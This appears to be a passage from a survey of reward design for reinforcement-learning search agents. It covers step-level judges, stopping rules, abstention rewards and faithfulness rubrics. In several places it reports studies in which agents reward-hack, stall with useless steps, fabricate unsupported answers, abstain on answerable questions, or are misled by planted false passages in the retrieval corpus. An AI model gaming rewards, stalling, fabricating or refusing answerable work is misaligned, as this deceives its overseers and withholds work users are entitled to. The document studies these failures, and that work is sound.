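The rankings yield pairs of a better and a worse action. Xiong and colleagues used these to train the agent directly to prefer the better one, and also to train a critic, a separate model that gives each action a score r. The critic learns to make this probability large:

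probability that the first action is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_first − r_second))

To answer a question, the finished agent proposes ten actions at each step and the critic picks one. This requires extra computation for every answer, in addition to the GPT-4o calls for the labels. However, the critic can transfer between models. One trained on rollouts from an 8B Llama model raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on medical exam questions from 76.8% to 78.1%.

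Xiong and colleagues also varied the source of the critic's labels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent reached an F1 of 57.9% with a critic trained on GPT-4o's labels and 55.6% with one trained on outcomes alone. It reached only 49.6% when the labels came from repeated attempts to finish the question from each step. Xiong and colleagues attribute this low score to answers from memory, which make a useless search look productive. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgments 85.8% of the time on the medical questions.

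Wen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *SmartSearch*, combine a judge with a rule. A query scores 1 only if it passes both of these tests, and otherwise 0:

- Novelty: no more than K of the retrieved documents appeared in earlier searches.
- Usefulness: the judge finds that the query was necessary and that the results contain what it was looking for.

The judge sees the gold answer and the rollout so far. To save computation, Wen and colleagues had a 32B model label examples and trained a 3B model to reproduce its labels. On 100 rollouts, the large model agreed with human annotators on nearly 90% of queries and the small one on over 80%. Using the large model throughout, instead of the small one, improved the agent's F1 by less than one point and took almost five times as long per question.

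Wen and colleagues use the scores in several ways during training. In the first stage, which teaches the agent by imitation, they dropped every rollout that contained a bad query. This left 60% of the data, yet average exact match rose from 28.7% to 31.7%. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, they adjust the reward of the whole rollout according to the number of good or bad queries, so the credit goes to everything the agent wrote even though the judge scores each query separately.

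### Four queries under two rules

In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the question is which American actor, born on February 15, 1914, stars in *An Annapolis Story*. The answer is Kevin McCarthy, who shares his name with an American politician. The table gives StepSearch's step reward and the *SmartSearch* score for four successive queries. Queries 1, 3 and 4 come from the example. The exact sets of passages, the similarity figures and query 2 are invented. The two reference documents are the articles on the film and the actor, and K is 2.

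| Query | What it returns | StepSearch | *SmartSearch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. stars in "An Annapolis Story" | the film's article and two unrelated passages | (1.0 + 0.1)/2 − 0 = +0.55 | 1 |
| 2. "An Annapolis Story" cast | the same three passages | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 3. birthdate of Kevin McCarthy | the politician's article and two unrelated passages, all new | (0 + 0.2)/2 − 0 = +0.10 | 0 |
| 4. birthdate of actor Kevin McCarthy | the actor's article and two passages already seen | (0 + 0.7)/2 − 2/3 = −0.32 | 1 |

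Both rules reward the good first query and reject the redundant second one, but they differ on the misdirected third query. StepSearch gives it a small reward because an article on one Kevin McCarthy shares words with an article on the other, while a judge can see that this is the wrong man.

They also differ on the fourth query, which finds the missing evidence. StepSearch deducts 0.67 for the two repeated passages and can add at most 0.5 for completing the match to one of two reference documents. The reward for a correct final answer can make up for this loss, but if the agent misreads the article, the search that found the actor scores lower than the search that found the politician.

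The *SmartSearch* score also has weaknesses. It treats a repeated query and a misdirected one as equally bad, and with K set to 1 it would also reject the fourth query. It gives 0 to any search that finds nothing, even if the query was sensible and the collection lacked the page. Liu, Niu and colleagues instead tell their labelling model to count a well-aimed search that finds nothing as good, provided the agent notices and searches again.

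### Judging a search in context

Liu, Niu and colleagues object to methods that score each step in isolation, and name StepSearch as one of them. This is not entirely fair, because StepSearch's gain and penalty both depend on earlier searches. But its step reward takes no account of how likely the agent now is to answer correctly, and their method adds exactly that. A reward model estimates f(t), the probability that the rollout will end in a right answer given everything up to step t, and the step earns

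reward(t) = log f(t) − log f(t−1)

A search that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.10. A search that leaves the probability unchanged gets 0, and one that halves it gets about −0.69. The rewards in a rollout add up to log f(final) − log f(start), so in principle the agent cannot increase its total by adding steps that don't raise the final probability. Liu, Niu and colleagues still found they needed to add a penalty that grows with each further search, to guard against reward hacking.

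The labels come from DeepSeek-V3's attempts at about 12,000 questions with known sub-questions and sub-answers, with five attempts per question. A model marked the "pivot" steps, those that obtained one of the known sub-answers. The 3B reward model learns to give these steps a positive reward and to predict the final outcome, which determines what the other steps earn. It matched the majority verdict of five human annotators on 91.6% of steps. Agreement was still 90.5% after the agent had gone through 100 training steps and its behaviour had changed.

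All these methods fix their criteria before training begins, whereas *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes them as the agent improves. A language model compares the best rollout in a group with the worst and the second best, then drafts rubrics, short written standards for good search behaviour. ARBOR keeps a draft only if it separates the rollouts and its scores correlate with the quality of their answers. The model then merges these drafts into general rubrics that apply to any question. One of the most used rubrics is about making precise queries about an entity and its attributes, and another is about stopping when the evidence is sufficient. ARBOR drops a rubric once it no longer separates good rollouts from bad ones.

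Two rubrics are active at a time. A judge compares pairs of rollouts under each, and the results adjust the reward:

reward = F1 of the answer + 0.1 × (rubric score − group average)

*ARBOR* gives one score to a rollout's whole search process, so it cannot single out a bad query. It helps most with groups that are tied on the base reward, where the rubric score alone determines the advantage. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B model, adding the rubric scores reduced the share of tied groups from 40.7% to 23.4%. Among groups in which every answer was wrong, the share fell by 61%.

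Reusing the rubrics seems to matter for accuracy, since a 14B agent trained with rubrics written separately for each question scored 4.1 points below one trained with plain GRPO. The drawback is that the method requires calls to a large commercial model throughout training, both to write the rubrics and to compare the rollouts.

### How large the gains are

Headline figures often compare a new method with agents that had different training data or preparation. *SmartSearch* reports an average exact match of 37.5%, against 24.5% for *Search-R1*. But when Wen and colleagues trained their own agent through the first two stages and finished with ordinary GRPO, it already reached 34.8%. The table therefore compares each method with the same team's closest baseline that used only the outcome (and any format reward) in its reinforcement learning. *PiCA* reports its gains as percentages of the baseline,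 so its baseline scores here are calculated from those gains.

| Method | Model | Baseline, average exact match | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.178 | 0.294 | +0.116 |
| StepSearch | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.322 | 0.362 | +0.040 |
| *SmartSearch*, last stage | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.348 | 0.375 | +0.027 |
| *PiCA* | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.402 | +0.102 |
| *PiCA* | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.344 | 0.396 | +0.052 |
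| *PiCA* | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.380 | 0.426 | +0.046 |
| *PiCA* | Qwen3 4B | 0.422 | 0.450 | +0.028 |
| *ARBOR* | Qwen3 4B | 0.461 | 0.479 | +0.018 |
| *ARBOR* | Qwen3 8B | 0.469 | 0.489 | +0.020 |
| *ARBOR* | Qwen3 14B | 0.498 | 0.513 | +0.015 |

*PiCA*'s averages cover all seven benchmarks, while the others cover the four multi-hop ones, so scores from different methods are not comparable. *ARBOR*'s gains look larger, at 2.0 to 4.2 points, when a language model decides whether answers are correct. That model also wrote and applied the rubrics during training, though Liu, Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend with an independent judge.

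Every comparison shows a gain, and the gains are largest where the outcome-only agent was weakest. This fits the argument about speed, since feedback on searches should help most where successes are rare. But a poorly tuned baseline would produce the same pattern. When Liu, Niu and colleagues allowed their 7B agents ten searches per question, the outcome-only agent's score rose to 0.429, slightly above *PiCA*'s score under the lower limit, and *PiCA*'s lead shrank from 0.046 to 0.026.

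## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

After every search, the agent must decide whether to answer or search again, and this decision is the hardest to score. A program can inspect what a query returned, but not what would have happened if the agent had stopped a step earlier or continued for another step. The right choice also depends on the question, the model's existing knowledge and how well it will use the text it has retrieved.

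*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) gives an example from the MuSiQue benchmark that shows all three. The task is to name the father of the performer of *Je dis aime*. One agent made a single query, which returned the right performer, Matthieu Chedid, along with a passage on Thomas Dutronc, and the agent answered with Dutronc's father. The evidence was enough for the first hop but not the second. A model that already knew the Chedid family could safely have stopped there, and one that read more carefully would have noticed the gap and searched again.

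A label such as "this question needs a search" can also become wrong during training. In *SAAS*, the share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Researchers use the word in three senses, which deserve separate names:

- **Supported:** the retrieved documents entail the right answer.
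- **Answerable:** this model would answer correctly now, from the documents and its memory together.
- **Settled:** further searching would not change the model's answer.

The senses often agree, but they can differ. These three situations are invented variations on the question about where the singer behind Curious was born.

| Situation | Supported | Answerable | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the passage that links the perfume to Britney Spears, but the model remembers where she was born. | no | yes | yes |
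| The agent has her biography but would answer "London", her grandmother's birthplace. Another search would correct this. | yes | no | no |
| Many pages repeat a false claim that she was born in Houston, and they fill the results of every query. | no | no | yes |

A reward based on support would penalise stopping in the first situation, even though the answer would be right, and give credit for stopping in the second, where it would be wrong. A reward based on whether the answer is settled would give credit for the wrong answer in the third.

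Different definitions of sufficient evidence may explain why studies disagree about the typical fault of trained search agents. *SAAS* finds that agents trained on outcomes search too much, and that about half of their searches come after they already have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that such agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of rollouts. For example, an agent that answers correctly from memory after one poor search has searched too much by one definition and too little by the other.

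### From sufficient context to stopping rules

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without requiring a gold answer. A context is sufficient if it makes some answer to the question plausible and definite. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The definition deliberately allows the context to contain a false answer, so the pages that give Houston as the answer would count as sufficient.

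On 115 difficult examples labelled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93% accurate at judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Checking whether the text contained the gold answer, as many search rewards do, was 81% accurate.

Joren and colleagues then showed that a program shouldn't simply block answers when the context is insufficient, because leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, some from guessing between two options, and some from a partial passage that supplied the one fact missing from the model's memory. Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient. Adding documents made them abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Using the sufficiency label together with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain worked better than using confidence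 alone, and raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%.

Later work turned such judgments into rules for stopping an agent without retraining it. *HALT* (2026) lists the claims the evidence must establish and stops the agent once retrieved sentences match all of them, which is close to testing for support. *TASR* (2026) tests whether the answer is settled. It adds one passage at a time and stops when the answer matches the previous round's and the model's probabilities favour it clearly enough.

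Repeating a false claim can make a wrong answer look settled. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added eight paraphrases of one false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the genuine evidence in place. The agents tested switched to the false answer on 58–73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. *Search-R1* agents cut their searches from 2.49 per question to about 1.9, whether the repeated claim was true or false, so they were stopping at the first passages that stated an answer. Three agents examined more closely followed the false claim only 25–34% of the time when they retrieved the genuine passage, against 70–85% when they didn't, so most of the damage came from stopping too early.

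### How HiPRAG scores the decision to search

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, check at every step whether the agent was right to search or to go without searching.

1. The prompt makes the agent write its reasoning as a series of marked steps. A search step contains some reasoning, a query, the retrieved text and a conclusion. A step without a search has only the reasoning and the conclusion. Fixed markers let a simple program separate the steps.
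2. To detect over-search, the program gives the query to the same model as a question in its own right, with no retrieved text. GPT-4.1 mini compares the reply with the step's conclusion. If they mean the same, the step counts as over-search.
3. To detect under-search, GPT-5 mini checks the reasoning and conclusion of each step without a search. If it finds an error, the step counts as under-search, on the assumption that the agent should have looked the fact up.
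4. The program calculates the share of steps with neither fault and adds a bonus in proportion, but only if the final answer and the format are both right.

With answer and format each equal to 1 or 0, the reward is

reward = 0.8 × answer + 0.2 × format + 0.4 × answer × format × (good steps / all steps)

A correct, well-formatted rollout earns between 1 and 1.4, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 however good its searches were. (The section on combining step rewards with the final result discusses such gates in general.)

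The over-search check tests whether the agent can answer one small question from memory. It checks only whether the two conclusions agree, so if a search fails and the agent falls back on a mistaken belief, the step counts as over-search even though the agent needed the information. The under-search check attributes every error to a missing search, even when the agent misread text it already had.

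Neither check covers an agent that stops too soon after a search. If the agent in the Chedid example took only one step, it might search and draw a wrong conclusion. The over-search check would pass that step as long as the model's unaided reply differed from that conclusion, and the under-search check would not apply. Only the wrong final answer would count against the agent.

Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer, which is more lenient than exact match. The over-search rate is the share of search steps that were unnecessary, and the under-search rate is the share of non-search steps that contain an error. All figures are percentages averaged over seven benchmarks.

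| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Reward | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | no bonus | 61.2 | 5.2 | 43.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | full bonus | 67.2 | 2.3 | 32.6 |
| 7B, PPO | no bonus | 53.3 | 7.6 | 33.9 |
| 7B, PPO | full bonus | 64.5 | 6.2 | 29.0 |
| 3B, PPO | no bonus | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| 3B, PPO | full bonus | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |
| 3B, PPO | bonus for avoiding over-search only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
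| 3B, PPO | bonus for avoiding under-search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |

The paper emphasizes that over-search fell from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from agents in earlier work. Compared with the same model trained without the bonus, over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. The 6-point gain in accuracy is more impressive, and it probably comes more from reducing under-search than from reducing over-search. For the 3B model, discouraging under-search alone produced most of the gain, while discouraging over-search alone slightly reduced accuracy. Under-search remains common, since nearly a third of the best agent's steps without a search contain an error.

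These rates depend heavily on the definition. *SAAS* trained a 7B agent with HiPRAG's method, and the agent searched on every question that it could have answered from memory. By the paper's measure, 19.5% of the agent's searches were redundant.

### Scoring reliability instead of correctness

Sun and colleagues object that a correct conclusion may be a lucky guess. HiPRAG compares a search with a single reply made without searching, so a model that guesses right once appears to know the answer. Sun and colleagues instead estimate how reliably the model would reach the right conclusion from the information it has.

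The estimate starts from uncertainty, which is low when the model gives high probability to each word of its conclusion:

uncertainty = average over the conclusion's tokens of −log(probability of the token)

Before training, Sun and colleagues collected 50,000 points at which an agent had searched, removed the retrieved text and had the model write 32 conclusions for each. A judge model marked them right or wrong. This gave a curve that converts average uncertainty into expected accuracy, which they call reliability. During training, the program removes the conclusion from each step, has the current model write new ones and reads their reliability off the curve. The scores are

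score of a step without a search = reliability − reference level

score of a search = reliability with the retrieved text − reliability without it

total reward = 0.8 × answer + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × average step score

The reference level is the reliability at the average uncertainty of those 50,000 points. Unlike HiPRAG's bonus, the average step score counts even when the final answer is wrong.

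The four Curious rollouts illustrate the difference. Assume that HiPRAG faults only A's third search and finds no error in D's one step. For the reliability method, assume that each of the first two searches in A and B raises reliability by 0.6, that their third searches and C's only search leave it unchanged, and that D's guess is 0.1 below the reference level. All four rollouts are formatted correctly.

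| Rollout | HiPRAG reward | GRPO advantage | Reliability reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the evidence, answers correctly | 1.27 | +0.88 | 1.08 | +1.12 |
| B: finds the evidence, answers wrongly | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.28 | −0.89 |
| C: misses it, answers wrongly | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.09 |
| D: answers correctly from memory | 1.40 | +1.11 | 0.98 | +0.87 |

HiPRAG scores D, the answer from memory, above A, the grounded one, and gives B and C the same score. The reliability method scores A above D and B slightly above C. If the model had been sure of Spears's birthplace, D could have scored as well as A. Both methods still give one advantage to the whole rollout, so A's needless third search gets the same advantage as its other steps.

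With a 7B model, Sun and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69.3%, against 67.2% for HiPRAG. HiPRAG's score on every benchmark is identical to the published one, so they may not have retrained it for the comparison. An experiment on a 3B model better isolates the effect of the step scores. Accuracy was 61.2% without them, 63.4% with only the score for non-search steps, 62.3% with only the score for searches, and 65.9% with both. Using the model's raw confidence instead of the fitted curve gave 61.9%, so most of the benefit depends on the curve.

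The agent also distributed its searches more sensibly. It made 20.9% fewer searches than Sun and colleagues' own version of HiPRAG on single-hop questions and 6.6% more on multi-hop ones. Each training step took 14.6% longer because the model had to write extra conclusions.

The method has a weakness that Sun and colleagues did not test. A passage with a false claim can make the model's conclusion more predictable, and the score would then reward the search that found it. They fitted the curve to conclusions written without the latest search results, and they kept it fixed while training changed the model. After training, they did confirm on 10,000 searches that larger gains in reliability went with larger gains in judged accuracy, but these searches used an ordinary copy of Wikipedia. (The section on inferring credit from final results covers methods that measure how a step changes the probability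 of the right answer.)

### Rewards for abstaining when evidence runs out

Sometimes the evidence is insufficient and another search won't help. Agents can recognise this and still keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned only irrelevant text. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Otherwise they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when the program forced it to answer. Rewarding agents for judging evidence accurately may therefore do little to teach them when to stop, unless the reward also applies to their next decision, whether to answer or search again.

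If the agent has nothing useful in memory either, it should say that it doesn't know. Exact match gives 0 both for this and for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the reward. In *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a 7B model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 51.3% after training on correctness, while its share of "I don't know" answers fell from 18.8% to 3.7%. Yang and colleagues deleted the passages that contained the answer and found that 100 steps of exact-match training cut abstention from 47% to 3–14%.

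An obvious remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. An agent that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and about 9% when λ = 0.1. Exact match corresponds to λ = 0, where any guess is worth making.

GRPO undoes this choice when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ. One abstention among five rollouts receives an advantage of +2 whether λ is 0.01 or 10. In their experiments, training with λ = 0.1 and ordinary GRPO made agents abstain on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They therefore subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. They also add a bonus for retrieving the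 supporting passages, which is the same whether the agent answers or abstains and so doesn't change the threshold. These changes, together with training on examples of careful checking, reduced to 29–31% the share of correct answers that eight false copies could overturn.

The same cancellation probably explains a striking failure in Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They gave abstaining a fixed reward of just 0.05 and trained a 7B agent that had not first learned to search by imitation. It ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions. Their own method sets the reward for each question according to p, the success rate of an agent already trained without abstention:

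reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

A smaller γ encourages the agent to try to answer. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.13 on a question that the earlier agent got right half the time and 0.45 on one that it got right 5% of the time. Another term lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises the reward if the agent abstains less often.

*BAPO* instead gives 0.5 for "I don't know" only when no rollout in the group is correct. It mostly withholds this reward until accuracy stops improving, and also when the group's answers vary widely, which suggests that the agent is still exploring. All figures in the table are percentages, and precision is the share of given answers that are right.

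| Agent | Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 7B, no imitation first | none | 49.3 | 50.0 | 1.7 |
| same | fixed at 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| same | set per question | 45.9 | 59.1 | 24.6 |
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 7B, imitation first | none | 55.2 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| same | fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 64.9 | 23.9 |
| same | set per question | 52.9 | 66.2 | 19.2 |
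| *BAPO*, 3B | none | 45.1 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| same | fixed at 0.5 | 30.6 | 62.4 | 53.1 |
| same | only if the whole group fails, with the delays | 44.8 | 52.8 | 16.8 |

Both adjusted rewards improve precision but lower accuracy slightly, while fixed rewards lower accuracy much more. The agents still abstain on some questions they could have answered. Liu, Yin and colleagues gave an agent trained without the abstention reward five attempts at each question their agents declined. It failed on 75–77% of them, so roughly a quarter were answerable.

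*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy on answerable questions levels off after about seven searches, while their ability to decline unanswerable ones falls with every additional search.

### Does penalising searches teach agents not to search?

The simplest way to discourage over-search is to subtract a little reward for each search. Critics object that the agent will learn to avoid searching altogether. The failure of the fixed penalty in *SAAS*, described earlier, supports this objection. So do HiPRAG's results, in which discouraging only over-search raised the under-search rate from 47.5% to 52.7%.

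*SAAS* itself uses a more selective penalty. For each question, the agent makes four attempts without the search engine and four with it. If at least two attempts without it succeed, each search lowers the reward by 0.05. If none of those succeeds but at least one attempt with the engine does, the 0.05 penalty applies only to each search beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. In all other cases, searches are not penalized. The penalty applies only to fully correct rollouts and starts only after accuracy has stopped improving.

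| Model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, *SAAS* | Searches, outcome only | Searches, *SAAS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The agents made roughly half to a third as many searches and lost 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. When the penalty applied from the start of training, however, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

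The loss in accuracy is larger than average on questions that need several searches. The 7B agent's accuracy held steady on TriviaQA but fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so some of the searches it dropped were probably useful. The penalty compares each rollout with the correct rollout that made the fewest searches, which may have been lucky. Suppose four correct rollouts make one, two, two and three searches. Their penalties are 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Because their rewards are otherwise equal, GRPO scales these small differences up to advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

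Some developers want the opposite behaviour. Lin and colleagues list two methods, ReZero and Pangu DeepDiver, that reward agents for retrying or making extra searches. But encouraging patience can lead to useless delay. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), an agent trained on when to answer learned to delay answering by taking steps that brought no evidence, such as turning on the spot in a simulated grid world.

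## Judging how evidence is read and combined into an answer

Once an agent has enough evidence, it still has to extract the relevant passage from the retrieved text, reason from it, and state an answer that the text supports. Exact match scores only the final answer, so it cannot distinguish a well-supported answer from a lucky guess or identify which of these steps caused a wrong one.

Five invented attempts at the question about the singer behind "Curious" illustrate the problem. In each, the agent writes notes on what it retrieved and then answers.

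| Attempt | Retrieved text | Agent's notes | Answer | Correct? | Supported by the retrieved text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | perfume passage, Spears's biography | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | McComb, Mississippi | yes | yes |
| Final slip | same | same | London | no | no |
| Misreading | same | Spears was born in London | London | no | no |
| From memory | perfume passage only | the singer is Britney Spears | McComb, Mississippi | yes | no |
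| False source | perfume passage, a page with a false claim | Spears was born in Houston, Texas | Houston, Texas | no | yes |

The answer from memory is correct but not grounded. The answer from the false source is wrong, although the agent read its evidence accurately. Exact match gives 1 to the sound attempt and the one from memory and 0 to the other three, even though the agent misread its evidence in only one of those three.

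### Rewarding the agent's notes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, train an agent to summarise the useful evidence after every search. They call the method AutoRefine. The summaries run to 100–200 tokens, against 600 or more for the documents. The reward is

- the F1 score of the answer, if that is above 0;
- 0.1, if the F1 score is 0 but the summaries together contain every word of the gold answer;
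- 0 otherwise.

This closely resembles the bonus that Jin and colleagues gave to failed rollouts. But AutoRefine checks what the agent wrote down, while their bonus depended on what the search engine returned. The table gives average exact match on the seven benchmarks for 3B models trained with GRPO.

| Training | Base model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and the 0.1 bonus | 0.405 | 0.396 |
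| Summaries, no bonus | 0.376 | 0.360 |
| Neither | 0.312 | 0.333 |

AutoRefine's bonus added 0.029 for the base model, whereas Jin and colleagues' bonus of the same size added 0.003 to a 3B base model that started from a similar score. A likely reason is that an agent can earn AutoRefine's bonus by reading better as well as by searching better, but the experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The gain from the summaries themselves may be less impressive than it looks, because Jin and colleagues brought the same base model to 0.382 just by adding a format reward.

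AutoRefine pays its bonus only when the answer scores 0, so an answer from memory earns as much as a grounded one. *R-Search* does distinguish them. Just before answering, the agent copies out the relevant evidence. A second model, a 3B Llama that training leaves unchanged, receives the question and this evidence but none of the documents, and gives its own answer. The total is

reward = F1 of the agent's answer + F1 of the second model's answer + format reward (at most 0.4)

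Every rollout can earn the evidence term, even if the agent's answer is wrong. The second model comes from a different family to reduce the effect of the agent's biases on the score. It may still be able to answer without the evidence, in which case poor evidence scores well. The agent could also write a remembered answer into its "evidence". It is instructed to keep the original wording, but the reward includes no check for this.

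Removing the evidence step and its rewards lowered the average F1 from 52.4% to 49.2% for a 3B model and from 58.6% to 57.2% for a 7B model. Because both were removed together, this does not show how much the rewards alone contributed. The full method scored only slightly higher than *Search-R1* trained on the same data, with a combined average of exact match and F1 of 47.6% versus 47.3% at 3B and 53.6% versus 52.3% at 7B.

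### Checking evidence, reasoning and answer against one another

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward faithfulness, by which they mean agreement between successive parts of a rollout. They define three checks: whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Existing agents already did well on the first, so the reward includes only the other two:

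reward = exact match + 0.05 × (reasoning uses the evidence) + 0.02 × (last reasoning contains the answer)

A simple text match determines the last term. For the evidence check, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14B model on most of them. On 100 examples that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the 14B model's labels matched the researcher's 91% of the time, and Claude's matched 85% of the time.

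They trained a 7B model with PPO on the *Search-R1* recipe. All figures are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Exact match | Reasoning uses the evidence | Last reasoning contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With a format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| With the evidence check | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With the answer check | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
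| With both checks | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The evidence check produced most of the improvement, and it improved the match between reasoning and answer slightly more than the reward aimed at that match did. The gain in accuracy is small but seems repeatable, since three further runs with the evidence check scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues measured the use of evidence with the same 14B model that supplied the reward. Some of the increase may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

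The format reward caused the agent to largely stop reasoning about the documents it retrieved, though its accuracy held up. In one rollout, it wrote only that it needed to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen" without connecting the name to the documents.

The timing of the faithfulness rewards also matters. The agents above trained on exact match alone for the first epoch (one pass through the data), then had the faithfulness rewards phased in over the next half epoch. When the evidence check applied from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match only 0.433, which Xu and colleagues call reward hacking. But accuracy was no worse than when training on exact match alone, so a developer who cares more about traceable reasoning might prefer that agent.

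The next table applies the three rewards to the five attempts. It leaves out the format reward, counts each faithfulness check once per rollout, and assumes that the second model in *R-Search* relies only on the agent's notes.

| Attempt | AutoRefine | *R-Search* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Final slip | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Misreading | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| From memory | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
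| False source | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

*R-Search* most clearly separates the sound attempt from the one made from memory, but it scores a correct answer without evidence no higher than a wrong answer that follows good evidence. Xu and colleagues' reward favours accurate reading even when the source is false. That is a reasonable way to judge reading, but it doesn't encourage the agent to look for a better source. Agents often fail to reach one. When Yang and colleagues planted false claims, 53–72% of rollouts reached the genuine evidence with one false copy, but only 20–31% did with eight.

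Faithfulness can change greatly while accuracy barely changes. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains an agent for medical questions, removing every faithfulness reward lowered accuracy only from 75.1% to 74.8% but raised the rate of fabrication from 4.7% to 28.5%. Much of the protection came from withholding credit for correct answers that were not faithful to the evidence, since removing only that rule raised fabrication to 12.8%. *Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tries to separate lucky answers from supported ones, by giving correct rollouts a bonus equal to the share of retrieved passages that a judge finds useful.

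### From a short answer to a list of criteria

A research report has no single gold answer. Developers therefore use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Chaining the Evidence* shows the idea on questions that still have short answers. A language model breaks each question into single statements with the names left blank. The perfume question becomes "Curious is a perfume by singer X" and "X was born in Y". A statement counts only if

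- the final response names everything that fills its blanks;
- the web pages cited in the response support it;
- it connects to the final answer through other supported statements.

The answer from memory fails on both statements. The agent has no source for the birthplace, so its well-sourced claim about the perfume does not connect to McComb. When the researchers removed the connection rule, a 4B agent's score on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, because the agent learned to satisfy statements with facts unrelated to its answer. The training also carried over to long reports. On DeepResearch Bench, which grades them, a 30B agent scored 42.0 with the rubric reward and 39.3 with the outcome reward alone.

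### Rubrics and citation checks for reports

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, train an 8B agent directly on questions that need a long report. For each criterion, the judge gives the finished report 0, 0.5 or 1. With weights that may be negative for faults,

rubric score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a report on Curious names the singer, which fully meets a criterion with weight 3; partly covers sales, which half meets a criterion with weight 2; and includes irrelevant computer code, a fault with weight −1. Its score is (3 + 1 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

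Shao and colleagues write the rubrics in two stages. Before training, a program searches the web or a collection of papers for each question, and a language model drafts criteria from the results. During training, the same language model compares several reports on the same question and adds criteria that separate the good from the bad. The program drops an added criterion once every report gets the same verdict on it, and keeps those whose verdicts vary most. *ARBOR*, described earlier, revises its rubrics for searches in a similar way. The added criteria can catch unexpected faults. When Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some of its responses were Python code. A new criterion penalised the code, which then became rarer.

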